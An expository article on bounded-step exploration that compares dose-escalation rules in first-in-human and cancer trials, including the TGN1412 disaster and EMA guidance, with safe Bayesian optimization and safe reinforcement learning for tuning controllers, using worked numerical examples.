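# Bounded-step exploration: rules that limit how far a trial or a learning controller may move when the safe region is only partly known

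## The problem of exploring when only part of the safe region is known

Bounded-step exploration is a family of rules for testing new drug doses or machine settings when some are harmful and nobody knows exactly where the harmful range begins. The tester starts from a dose or setting believed to be safe, limits how far each new one may be from those already tried, and moves on only when the latest results support it. Cancer doctors have worked this way for over half a century. Engineers later adopted the idea for machines that adjust their own controls.

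Conrad, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Phase I trial and pharmacokinetic study of berubicin (RTA 744)*, describe a typical medical case. Between 2005 and 2008 they gave people berubicin, a chemotherapy drug designed to reach brain tumours, for the first time. The first patient received 1.2 mg per square metre of body surface a day for three days. The protocol let the doctors double the dose from one patient to the next until someone had a side effect of grade 2 (moderate) or worse. Five patients took 1.2, 2.4 or 4.8 mg without serious problems, though only one of them took 4.8 mg. The next doubling, to 9.6 mg, was 28% above the 7.5 mg that the doctors eventually set as the highest tolerable dose and recommended for later trials. The main side effect that prevented higher doses was a shortage of neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection.

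The second case comes from *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), in which a program tuned the controller of a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The controller turns the arm back and forth to keep the rod upright. Two numbers, called gains, set how strongly the motor reacts to the angles of the arm and the rod, and the program could choose among 10,201 pairs of gains. A run counted as safe if the arm stayed within 90 degrees of its centre and the rod within 45 degrees of upright. The researchers supplied one pair they knew to work, (0.23, 0.40). Over 20 rounds the program tried other pairs without breaking either limit, and the best pair left the rod swaying much less than the first had.

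The two traditions have separate origins. Several groups devised "up-and-down" testing in the 1940s to measure hearing and the sensitivity of explosives. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) traces the most common rule in cancer trials, the 3+3 design, which treats patients three at a time, to a pharmacology course in Brussels in 1972. On the engineering side, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) dates Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to pick the next experiment, to 1964 and its first use on a real robot to 2007. The method had no safeguard against harmful experiments until *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that tests only settings it can certify as safe. One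 of the paper's applications was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries.

### The safe region and the certified set

A *setting* is a choice that the trial or the controller can change, such as a dose or a pair of gains. The *safe region* is the set of all settings that meet the safety limit, whether or not anyone knows they do. The *certified set* contains the settings that the evidence so far supports as safe, under stated assumptions. The *starting set* contains the settings that people accept as safe before exploration begins; for the pendulum, it was a single pair of gains.

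In drug trials, a *dose-limiting toxicity* (DLT) is a side effect, defined in advance, that is severe enough to count against raising the dose. The DLTs in the berubicin protocol included the most severe grade of blood-cell loss and a delay of more than a week in starting the next course. The limit of the safe region is the *maximum tolerated dose* (MTD), the highest dose with an acceptable probability of a DLT, often 20 to 33%. A dose inside the safe region can therefore still harm some patients.

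The safe region also depends on how a setting is applied. In *A Phase I Study of PF-07062119*, Fakih, Doi and colleagues (2026) put the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) of an antibody for digestive-tract cancers at 800 μg. They then gave new patients a smaller first dose of 400 μg, along with drugs to reduce the immune reaction. With that preparation, they could raise the dose as high as 3,700 μg, and they recommended 2,100 μg for further study.

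A single dial can show how a certified set grows. Suppose the dial runs from 0 to 10, and each setting x has a safety margin f(x), the amount by which the result stays within the limit. A setting is safe if f(x) is zero or more. The true margin is 5 − x for the lower part of the dial, so harm begins just above 5. Settings from 8 to 10 are also safe. The operator knows only that setting 2 is safe and that the margin never changes by more than 2 per unit of the dial.

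A test at 2 shows a margin of 3. Even if the margin falls at its maximum rate of 2 per unit, it won't reach zero for another 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 units, so the operator can certify everything up to 3.5 and run the next test there.

| Test | Setting tried | Margin found | Certified set now reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 3.000 | 3.500 |
| 2 | 3.500 | 1.500 | 4.250 |
| 3 | 4.250 | 0.750 | 4.625 |
| 4 | 4.625 | 0.375 | 4.813 |

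Each test closes half of the remaining gap to 5, so the steps shrink with the margin and no test crosses it. If the operator allows for measurement error with a cautious estimate that is always 0.3 below the true margin, growth stops at 4.7 instead of approaching 5.

Sui and colleagues write the same step as a formula. A new setting x′ joins the certified set if some setting x already in it satisfies f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here h is the safety limit, ε the error left after testing, d the distance between the two settings and L the greatest possible steepness. Repeating the step until no more settings join gives the largest set that any method with that error can certify using this assumption. The best setting on the whole dial may lie outside this set. The stretch from 8 to 10 does, because a harmful gap separates it from the start, and certifying it would require a second starting point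 on the far side.

### Why no rule can begin from nothing

Sui and colleagues call the problem "clearly a hopeless task" if no assumptions are made. One reason is that if nobody knows a safe setting, the first test is a guess.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to run SafeOpt on a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two gains of a small four-rotor drone, starting at (−0.4, −0.4), where it flew badly but stably. None of their 30 experiments fell below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where its model was least certain, and those gains make the drone unstable. The first controller must also perform somewhat better than the threshold requires. If they had set the threshold equal to that controller's performance, no neighbouring setting would have qualified. Likewise,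 if a setting on the dial has a margin of zero, no other setting can be certified from it.

The other reason is that a test result applies only to the setting tested, unless an assumption links that setting to others. These *linking assumptions* have three common forms.

Dose-finding trials assume that the risk of a dose-limiting toxicity never falls as the dose rises. If 4.8 mg is tolerable, then so is 2.4 mg, but 9.6 mg may not be. Every increase therefore risks reaching an intolerable dose. The *increment cap*, the largest increase allowed from one setting to the next, limits that risk. The berubicin trial had a cap of 100%, and its third doubling reached a dose that was not tolerable.

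Engineers often assume a *Lipschitz constant* instead, which is a limit on how fast a function can change per unit of distance, such as the limit of 2 on the dial. This lets them certify settings in every direction, far more than assuming rising harm does, but only if the limit is correct. If the operator had assumed a limit of 0.5, the first test would have certified every setting up to 8, including the whole harmful stretch.

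The third kind of link is a statistical model, such as a *Gaussian process*, which models an unknown function on the assumption that nearby settings give similar results. For each setting, it gives an estimate and an uncertainty that grows with distance from the settings already tested.

Such a model yields a *confidence bound*, a limit that an unknown quantity stays above or below with a stated probability. These bounds can be very wide when data are few. Jaki and colleagues calculate that one DLT among three patients gives a best estimate of 33% for the risk, with 95% confidence bounds of 0.8% and 90.6%. For a controller, the usual lower bound is the estimate minus some multiple of the uncertainty. With a multiple of 2 and an uncertainty of 1, a setting with an estimated margin of 3 has a lower bound of 1 and qualifies, while a setting with an estimated margin of 1.5 has a lower bound of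 −0.5 and does not. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, warn that most programs use 2 or some other constant with no theory behind it, and their numerical experiments show that the true function can then fall outside the bounds.

Tokmak and colleagues used a related model on the pendulum. Their program drew many random functions that agreed with the runs so far, allowing for noise, and certified a pair of gains only if the pair stayed within both limits under every one of those functions.

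Many controllers must learn far more than two gains. In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. Safety here depends on the states the system passes through, such as a car's position and speed, and an action that looks harmless can make a crash seconds later unavoidable.

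Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that in systems without randomness, once the certified set is as large as the current model permits, it can grow only if the model becomes more exact about what happens outside the set. All the data come from inside, so some form of continuity has to link them to what happens outside.

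### The shared loop

Once they have a starting set and a link, trials and controllers follow the same cycle: start, cap the move, test, observe, update, then go up, stay, come down or stop. The two opening cases follow these steps as shown below.

| Step | Berubicin trial | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2 mg/m² a day | Gains (0.23, 0.40) |
| Cap the move | At most double; smaller increases after a grade 2 side effect | Certified pairs only |
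| Test | Three daily infusions | One run of 1,000 time steps |
| Observe | Side effects during the first three-week course | Largest angles of arm and rod, and a score for balance |
| Update | Count the DLTs at that dose | Recompute the bounds for all 10,201 pairs |
| Decide | Raise the dose, add patients at the same dose, or fall back if two of six have a DLT | Try the most uncertain pair that might be the best or might enlarge the set; stop after 20 rounds |

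In the pendulum example, the model limits distance indirectly, without a fixed cap. Its bounds widen farther from the tested pairs, until no more pairs qualify as safe. In a trial, the protocol sets a fixed cap, though results can tighten it. Fakih and colleagues began at 45 μg and allowed each increase to at most triple the dose. After a dose-limiting toxicity, or two less severe but clinically significant reactions to the drug, each increase could at most double the dose.

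Trials usually test a *cohort*, a small group treated at the same dose before the next dosing decision. *First‐In‐Human Study to Assess the Pharmacokinetics and Safety of DS‐6016a* describes six cohorts of eight healthy adults, each with six people on the drug and two on placebo, at doses from 5 to 1,000 mg. In each cohort, one person received the drug and one received placebo first, and the other six waited until 24 hours had passed without a safety concern. The doctors then monitored the whole cohort for 14 days and reviewed the results before anyone received the next dose, which was two to about three times as large.

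When a learning controller has a larger certified set, it can collect data from a wider area. The data make its model more accurate, which in turn lets it certify a larger set. Yang and colleagues call the point where neither the set nor the model can improve further the equilibrium of safe exploration. The certified set at that point can still be smaller than the true safe region.

### Three kinds of promise

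Guarantees for these rules define "safe" differently. The strictest common one is that, with high probability, no test in the whole run will break the limit. Sui and colleagues prove this for SafeOpt with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, provided the assumptions hold. Tokmak and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that each round taken alone is safe with probability at least 90%. Over 20 rounds, that would allow two violations on average, so their record of no violations was better than the theorem required. Stenger and colleagues distinguish both guarantees from constrained optimization, in which only the final setting has to meet the limit.

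Most cancer trials allow a certain rate of harm. For instance, *Quemliclustat and chemotherapy with or without zimberelimab in metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma* defines the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) as the highest dose at which fewer than 33% of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). Jaki and colleagues explain that doctors commonly assume cell-killing drugs work better as they become more toxic, so a dose that causes no DLTs is probably too weak. Doctors therefore look for the dose that carries a chosen risk of a DLT, say 25%. At that dose, a cohort of six has an 82% chance of at least one DLT.

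A limit on average harm is common in reinforcement learning. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assigns a number to each harmful event, for example 1 for every collision of a robot, and requires the expected total per episode to stay below a limit d. Its starting set consists of whole policies, which could come from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. The paper proves that, with high probability, every policy the program tries respects the limit. Single episodes may still exceed it. With d = 0.1, a robot may collide once in every ten episodes on average, or ten times in one episode out of a hundred.

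## Choosing the first setting and the outer limit

No human results exist for a new drug, so researchers have to work out the first human dose from tests on animals and on cells in the laboratory. The two main methods are to work down from a dose that did not harm animals and to work up from the smallest dose likely to have any effect on a person.

### Two ways to calculate a first dose

The first method begins with the *no-observed-adverse-effect level* (NOAEL), the highest dose that causes no detectable harm in an animal study. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*, lists the steps that the US Food and Drug Administration recommended in 2005. Researchers find the NOAEL in each species and convert it to a human equivalent dose, usually in proportion to body surface area. They pick the most suitable species, or by default the one that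 gives the lowest human dose. Then they divide that dose by a safety factor, normally 10 or more, and check the result against the dose at which the drug should start to work.

*Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of the oligomer modulator anle138b with exposure levels* gives a typical calculation of a first human dose, for a drug that had worked in mice with a form of Parkinson's disease. Rats tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day and monkeys 125 mg. These doses convert to 8.1 and 40.3 mg/kg for a person. Dividing the lower figure by 10 gave 0.8 mg/kg, or about 50 mg for someone weighing 60 kg.

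The conversion is uncertain because harm depends on *exposure* (how much drug is in the blood and for how long), and animals clear drugs at different rates from people. *Beyond Body Weight* (Mallillin, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fits a line through the clearance rates of an imaginary drug in four species. The line fits well and predicts that a person would clear 110 mL of blood a minute, but the 95% prediction interval runs from 6 to 1,970 mL. At 6 mL a minute, a dose would produce about 18 times the expected total exposure, which is more than a safety factor of 10 would cover.

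The second method looks for the *minimal anticipated biological effect level* (MABEL), the smallest dose expected to have a measurable effect in humans. Researchers expose human cells to the drug and find the concentration that produces a small part of the full effect, such as 10 or 20%. In the simplest version, they multiply it by the volume of plasma, the liquid part of the blood:

first dose = lowest active concentration × plasma volume

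The first dose of a drug can depend heavily on which effect researchers measure. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* compares several laboratory tests of an antibody against brain tumours. The killing of tumour cells reached 20% of its maximum at 1.34 nanograms per mL, which corresponds to a dose of 4 micrograms for a 70 kg patient with 3 litres of plasma. Binding to the tumour's target protein needed a concentration nearly 7,700 times as high. The researchers based the first dose on the most sensitive test.

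Sometimes the two methods give similar doses. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974 targeting* reports 4.9 nanograms per kg from human cells and 3.2 from the NOAEL, and the researchers chose 3. The next example uses invented numbers for an antibody to show how much the methods can differ. The patient weighs 60 kg and has 3 litres of plasma.

| Step (invented numbers) | From harm in monkeys | From activity in human cells |
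|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | No harm at 30 mg/kg | 20% of full effect at 0.02 mg per litre |
| Convert to a human dose | 30 ÷ 3 = 10 mg/kg | 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 mg |
| Apply a safety factor | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 mg/kg | None |
| First dose | 60 mg | 0.06 mg |

The first method gives a dose 1,000 times as large as the second. That dose would produce a plasma concentration of 20 mg of antibody per litre, but human cells begin to respond at 0.02 mg per litre. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The gap could arise if the antibody hardly acts on monkey cells, because then even a very large dose would leave the monkeys unharmed.

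### The TGN1412 trial

Six healthy men ended up in intensive care in London in March 2006 because of a gap of this kind. They had received TGN1412, an antibody that binds to CD28, a protein on the surface of T cells. T cells are immune cells that normally need two signals to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them with one. The German company TeGenero hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body.

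Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men, give the dose as 0.1 mg/kg in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Later accounts differ on where that figure came from. Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues (2018) write in *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* that the men received the NOAEL itself. In *TGN1412*, Attarwala (2010) correctly puts the dose at one five-hundredth of the NOAEL but adds that the company used the MABEL approach.

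According to Sims's reconstruction, monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg, equivalent to 16 mg/kg in a person. A safety factor of 10 would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg, but TeGenero used a factor of 160 and arrived at 0.1 mg/kg, which looked very cautious.

Sims also calculates the starting dose that the other method would have given. The antibody occupies a share of CD28 molecules roughly equal to C ÷ (C + K), where C is its concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. For a 70 kg man, a dose of 0.1 mg/kg puts 7 mg in about 2.5 litres of plasma, or 18.7 nanomoles per litre. K is 1.88 nanomoles per litre, so occupancy would be about 91%. Sims suggests that a drug that switches CD28 on should start below 10%, which means about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of the dose the men received. The official inquiry calculated an occupancy of 86 to 91%. *Toward experimental assessment of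 receptor occupancy* describes a later laboratory measurement of about 45 to 80%, which is still far above 10%.

The timetable in the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) shows one infusion every ten minutes from 8:00. Six men received the drug, the last of them starting at 9:00, and two received a placebo. The earliest symptom Suntharalingam and colleagues record is a headache 50 minutes after the infusion. By the time the first man could have felt anything, four others had received the drug or were receiving it. TeGenero had told the ethics committee that a dangerous release of cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive inflammation, was possible but unlikely. Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the short intervals.

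Within 90 minutes all six men were ill, with back pain, headaches, nausea or diarrhoea. About four hours after the infusions their blood pressure fell. Within eight hours their blood had lost about 97% of its lymphocytes, a group of immune cells that includes T cells. The trial unit had sent the blood samples to an outside laboratory, so its doctors did not have the results as the men got worse. Between 12 and 16 hours after dosing, the men went into intensive care with failing lungs and kidneys. All six needed machines to filter their blood, and two needed ventilators. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* (Brown, 2018) reports that they all survived, but one lost all his toes.

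TeGenero had chosen monkeys because their CD28 closely resembles the human protein. In *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, researchers sequenced the gene in 25 monkeys and found that the part of the protein outside the cell was identical to the human version. This rules out a suggestion, repeated by Attarwala, that this part differs by up to 4%. The species probably differ in which cells carry the protein. Brown describes research from 2010 showing that human effector memory T cells, which can release large amounts of cytokines, have CD28 on their surface, while the same cells in monkeys do not. This evidence comes from cells in the laboratory, but the cytokines they released were largely the ones doctors had found in the volunteers.

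The company's tests on human cells had also missed the danger. ScienceBusiness' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* (2007) reports that British government scientists took six months to reproduce the reaction. It appeared in human cells only when the test took place on a surface, as it would in an organ, instead of in free solution. Monkey cells did not react even then. A MABEL calculation based on a test that missed the reaction could therefore have failed too.

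The inquiry, led by the immunologist Gordon Duff, concluded that the laboratory and animal studies "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", although they met the rules of the time. It made 22 recommendations. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* highlights more cautious dosing, sharing of safety information and independent expert advice for regulators. The inquiry also recommended giving a new drug to volunteers one at a time, with time to observe each. Britain's regulator had already begun in May 2006 to seek outside advice on every first trial of an antibody.

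A cap on dose increases would not have helped these men. The protocol called for 32 volunteers in groups of eight, and the disaster happened in the first group, before any increase was due. Such a cap limits each dose relative to the one before, so it cannot correct a first dose that is already too high.

The antibody later returned to trials under the name TAB08. Brown reports that the new trial began at a dose 1,000 times lower than the 2006 dose and that volunteers had no release of inflammatory cytokines. A trial that started at this lower dose and doubled it each time would test nine more doses before reaching the 2006 dose, and a milder reaction at any of them could warn the doctors.

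### What European regulators now require

The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on these trials in 2007. It revised the guideline after a second disaster, in Rennes in 2016. Karakunnel and colleagues explain that volunteers there had taken single doses of up to 100 mg of the drug, BIA 10-2474, without safety concerns. Six others then took 50 mg a day for several days and developed severe neurological symptoms, and one died.

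The revision, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), took effect in February 2018. It is still in force; the agency's web page for the guideline lists it as the current version.

For healthy volunteers, the first dose should normally produce less exposure than the dose at which the drug becomes pharmacologically active. Companies may base it on the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) or the active dose, depending on how uncertain they are about the drug's target and the relevance of the animal results. They should use the most relevant animal species, even if another is more sensitive. The agency sets no standard safety factor, so companies must justify their own, taking into account how new the drug is, how long its effects last and how steeply they rise with the dose.

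Patients may start at a higher dose, because a very low one can be inappropriate for someone with severe disease. In the invented example above, a trial that began at 0.06 mg and doubled the dose each time would take ten increases to reach 60 mg. If 60 mg were the effective dose, nearly all the early patients would get too little to benefit.

A safe starting dose does not make later doses safe because, as Sims points out, even a trial that begins at a fraction of the MABEL will eventually reach doses that act on the body. The agency therefore requires the company to fix a maximum exposure for each part of the study in advance and to state a maximum fold increase between groups. The company must justify the maximum exposure from all the animal and human data. It should consider the point at which the drug has fully blocked or activated its target, since more drug would bring no further benefit.

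In healthy volunteers, exposure should generally stay within the range expected to have the intended effect. The agency considers it inappropriate to keep raising their dose in search of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). Researchers may look for the MTD in patients but must not exceed it once they have found it. A company needs approval for a substantial protocol amendment to go beyond the planned maximum exposure, so the doctors running the trial cannot raise the limit just because the last group did well.

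The limit applies to exposure because dose predicts exposure imperfectly. If doubling the dose triples the concentration in the blood, a trial can exceed its safe exposure before it reaches its planned top dose. Where researchers cannot measure exposure adequately, the agency accepts a maximum dose instead.

### Where a controller's starting set comes from

Researchers running a drug trial can always choose a smaller first dose, and a dose of zero has no effect, but many machines have no harmless minimum setting. If both gains in the pendulum experiment were zero, the motor would do nothing and the rod would fall. Engineers therefore need to start from a setting that already works, which they usually take from an existing controller, a simulation or records of past operation.

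An existing controller offers the most direct evidence of a safe first setting, because the real machine has run with it. Berkenkamp and colleagues started their drone with one. But the evidence covers only the conditions of past flights, so a drone that is stable indoors may become unstable in wind or with a heavier load.

The record may also be too short. Suppose a controller has completed 30 independent runs without a failure. A controller that fails in 9.5% of runs would have a 5% chance of completing all 30, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

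A simulation lets engineers try thousands of settings, including harmful ones, without damaging anything. But it can mislead them, as the monkey tests misled TeGenero, if it matches the real system in everything they checked but omits something important, such as a delay in the motor.

On the dial from the previous section, harm begins just above 5. If a simulator wrongly puts that point at 7, an engineer might start at 6, thinking it was safe, and the first real test would do harm. Engineers can reduce this risk by varying the simulator's friction, weights and delays and keeping only settings that work in every version. This protects against wrong values for these quantities, but not against an effect that every version leaves out.

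Records of past operation come from the real system and may cover years of use, but they show what people chose to do, often for reasons that the data do not include. If drivers take a bend fast only when the road is dry, the log will contain many fast, safe turns, and a program that cannot detect water on the road may copy them in the rain. Some logged actions were safe only because a person corrected them a moment later, and a program that learns the action without the correction has learned something dangerous. The log may also be missing the worst runs, if a crash destroyed the recorder or someone removed failed runs.

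The mathematical guarantees do not cover these mistakes. SafeOpt's guarantee, for example, holds only if every setting in the starting set is safe. If the first setting is harmful, SafeOpt breaks the limit on its first test, however high a probability of safety the user asked for.

### An outer limit for the controller

Engineers can also fix an outer limit before exploration begins, as drug trials do. The pendulum program could choose only among 10,201 pairs of gains, whatever its model learned. The limit is most useful when it is based on evidence separate from the model, such as a manufacturer's rating for a motor, because a single mistake is then less likely to make both the model and the limit wrong.

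Suppose the engineer forbids any setting above 4.5 on the dial. If the operator has the correct limit on steepness, 2 per unit, the program loses only a little range, because exploration stops at 4.5 instead of approaching 5. If the operator assumes a steepness limit so low that the first test certifies harmful settings as safe, the outer limit keeps the program away from them. An outer limit of 6 would still let the program try harmful settings between 5 and 6.

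Limiting a controller's settings only indirectly limits what the machine does, just as a maximum dose only indirectly limits a patient's exposure to the drug. The same gains can produce a gentle movement on one run and a violent one on another, depending on how the machine starts and what disturbs it. Engineers therefore often also limit something they can measure, such as speed, temperature or motor current. The learning program should not be able to change either limit, because a run of good results or a mistake in its model could lead it to relax the protection against its own errors.

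## Setting the largest allowed increase

A trial with a safe first dose and a sensible maximum can still do harm if it moves between them too quickly. The increment cap limits how far a dose can overshoot the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). If the last dose was tolerable, the next dose can be at most twice the MTD with a 100% cap, and at most a third above it with a 33% cap.

The berubicin trial's cap allowed a much larger overshoot than the 28% that occurred, and a lower first dose could have made the trial more dangerous. If the doctors had started at 0.93 mg instead of 1.2 mg, three doublings would have brought the dose to 7.44 mg, just below the MTD of 7.5 mg, and a fourth would have brought it to 14.88 mg, almost twice the MTD. Only a side effect at 7.44 mg or below would have slowed the increases.

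### Forms of cap

The simplest cap lets doctors raise the dose by only one level at a time on a list that the protocol sets in advance. How well this protects patients depends on how far apart the doses are. crmPack's *Determine the maximum possible next dose*, a help page for a free program that designs dose-finding trials, uses a list that begins 0.1, 0.5, 1.5, 3, 6, 8 and 10 and then rises by 2 at a time to 80. The first step up this list multiplies the dose by five, and the last raises it by less than 3%.

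Jaki and colleagues give a hypothetical example with only four doses, in which the lower two rarely cause a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) and the upper two almost always do. A trial of these doses would go from one that is probably too weak to one that is far too toxic in a single permitted step. Its results would show only that the right dose lies between those two.

A fixed ratio gives the same protection along the whole range. With a cap of 100%, the dose can at most double, whether from 1 mg to 2 mg or from 40 mg to 80 mg. This suits drugs because statistical models of toxicity usually work with the logarithm of the dose, where every doubling is a step of equal length. A ratio works badly for many controllers, such as the drone, whose gains started at −0.4 and could never become positive by doubling. Engineers therefore usually cap the distance between settings, for instance with a Lipschitz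 constant.

The *modified Fibonacci* ladder, long the usual choice in cancer trials, raises the dose by smaller percentages as the trial goes on: 100, 67, 50 and 40%, then 33% for every later step. If the first dose is 1 mg, the next doses are 2, 3.3, 5, 7, 9.3 and 12.4 mg. The ladder is named after the Fibonacci sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, but the increases in that sequence settle at about 62%.

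The ladder relies on the trial starting far below the harmful range, so that the large early increases are harmless and the later ones are small by the time the dose nears that range. But the size of each increase depends on how many steps have been taken, which is a poor guide to how close the dose is to causing harm. If the first dose is nearer the MTD than expected, the largest increase comes at the most dangerous point.

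Trials that report using the modified Fibonacci ladder do not always follow it. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, reviewed 81 cancer trials that reported using it. The median increases were close to the ladder's, at 100%, then 50%, then about 33%, but in 13 of the trials at least one increase was well above what the ladder allows. Penel and Kramar recommend that researchers drop the term and list every dose instead.

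A cap can also tighten as the dose rises. *Model-based Dose Escalation Designs in R with crmPack*, by Sabanés Bové, Yeung and colleagues (2019), works through a diabetes trial that capped increases at 100% below 100 mg, 50% from 100 mg and 33% from 200 mg. The last cohort took 100 mg, so the cap allowed 150 mg. One of the three patients on the drug had had a dose-limiting toxicity, and the statistical model's recommended dose was 100 mg again. Doctors can always choose a lower dose than the cap allows.

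Other caps tighten after harm. crmPack's manual, *Object-Oriented Implementation of Dose Escalation Designs*, gives an example that lets the dose double while there have been no dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), rise by 33% after one or two, and rise by 20% after three or more. The designer can count DLTs over the whole trial or only in the current cohort. Suppose one patient has a DLT at 6 mg and the next cohort, at 8 mg, has none. If the count covers the whole trial, the cap stays at 33%. If it covers only the current cohort, the dose may double again. A cohort of three without a DLT is weak evidence for allowing that increase, because this happens 42% of the time even at a dose with a 25% risk.

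The cap is also easy to enter incorrectly. The software records the relative increase, so a value of 1 means "at most double". Someone who enters 2 to allow doubling has allowed the dose to triple.

### Counting from the last dose or the highest

A trial sometimes lowers the dose before raising it again, so the protocol must specify which dose the cap is measured from. crmPack's *IncrementsDoseLevels* lets the designer choose between the last dose, which is the default, and the highest dose given so far. If a trial has reached 8 mg and then dropped to 3 mg, a cap that allows doubling lets the next cohort take up to 6 mg when measured from the last dose, but up to 16 mg, more than five times what the previous patients took, when measured from the highest.

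In a design for cancer drugs with delayed effects, *Joint TITE-CRM* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2024) measures the allowed increase from the highest dose tried so far. A trial that has gone down from 8 mg to 3 mg could then go straight to 16 mg. This is reasonable if 8 mg was tolerable. Each cohort consists of new patients, so no patient's own dose jumps from 3 mg to 16 mg. But if the trial went down because 8 mg did harm, the highest dose is a poor baseline for the next increase.

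Barnett and colleagues therefore add a second rule, which excludes a dose and all higher doses if the probability that its DLT risk exceeds 30% is greater than 95%. The rule takes effect only after three DLTs in three patients, four in six or five in nine. After two DLTs in three patients, the probability is about 92% and the dose is still allowed, so until the rule takes effect the design depends on its statistical model to limit the dose.

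For a machine, it is usually safer to measure the increase from the last setting. The same machine undergoes every change, and a sudden jump between two settings can shake it badly even if each works well on its own.

### Taking the smallest of several caps

Designers often combine caps and let the strictest one decide. In the crmPack help page's example, eight patients have taken 0.1, 0.5, 1.5, 3, 6, 8, 8 and 8, and one of the three at 8 has had a DLT. The page applies several rules to this record:

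| Rule | Highest dose allowed |
|---|---|
| At most double while the last dose is below 20 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| At most 33% more after one or two DLTs | 8 × 1.33 = 10.64 |
| At most two levels up the list | 12 |

The smallest of these is 10.64, which is not a listed dose, so the next cohort can take at most 10, the highest listed dose below that cap. The actual increase is 25%, below the limit set by each of the rules.

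If a coarser list went from 8 straight to 12, the same cap would keep the trial at 8 because no higher dose would qualify. The example's record has this problem near the start. A strict doubling rule would have allowed at most 0.2 after the first patient, but the next dose on the list was 0.5. Designers therefore need to choose the list and the caps together.

When a trial has several caps, the strictest one applies, so adding another can slow the trial down but never speed it up. If the designers set one cap too loosely, a stricter one still limits the increase. crmPack (2026) has nine kinds of increment rule, including one that combines others by taking their minimum.

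### How much risk one step can add

A cap limits the dose, but what matters to the next patient is the risk of harm. To relate the two, it helps to use the *odds* of harm, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A risk of 10% means odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.111.

Suppose the logarithm of the odds rises by at most b for each unit of the natural logarithm of the dose. Multiplying the dose by k adds ln k to the logarithm of the dose, so it adds at most b × ln k to the logarithm of the odds. In terms of the odds themselves:

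new odds ≤ old odds × k^b

Take a current risk of 10% and b = 2. Doubling the dose multiplies the odds by at most 2², or 4, which brings them to 0.444 and the risk to 31%. An increase of one third multiplies them by at most 1.78, which brings the risk to 16%. For a drug with a steeper curve, the same steps are much more dangerous:

| Steepness b | Highest risk after a one-third increase | Highest risk after doubling |
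|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 18% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% |
| 4 | 26% | 64% |
| 9 | 60% | 98% |

The formula also gives the largest step that keeps the risk within a chosen limit. If the current risk is 10% and the limit is 25%, the odds can triple, so the dose can rise by a factor of 3^(1/b). This allows an increase of 73% if b is 2, 32% if b is 4 and 13% if b is 9.

Nobody knows b for a new drug. *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, 1997) gives some idea of how much it varies, using a model fitted to the results of 20 trials of nine cancer drugs. In the model, the severity of a reaction depends on the logarithm of the dose plus two random amounts, one for the patient and one for the course of treatment. If the combined spread of the random amounts, σ, is small, nearly everyone reaches the threshold for a DLT at about the same dose,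 so the risk rises steeply. The steepness b is roughly 1.7 ÷ σ.

Their estimates of σ imply values of b from about 0.6 to 9, with a median of about 2. The values vary even between trials of the same drug. Two trials of pyrazine diazohydroxide imply a b of about 2.7, while a third, in which patients received the drug on five days in a row, implies about 9. Some of this variation must come from the small size of the trials, but doctors planning a new trial have no better data.

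The risk at the current dose is also uncertain. A dose with a 30% risk of a DLT produces none in a cohort of three about a third of the time. If b is 2, doubling such a dose could raise the risk to 63%, even though the last three patients had no DLTs.

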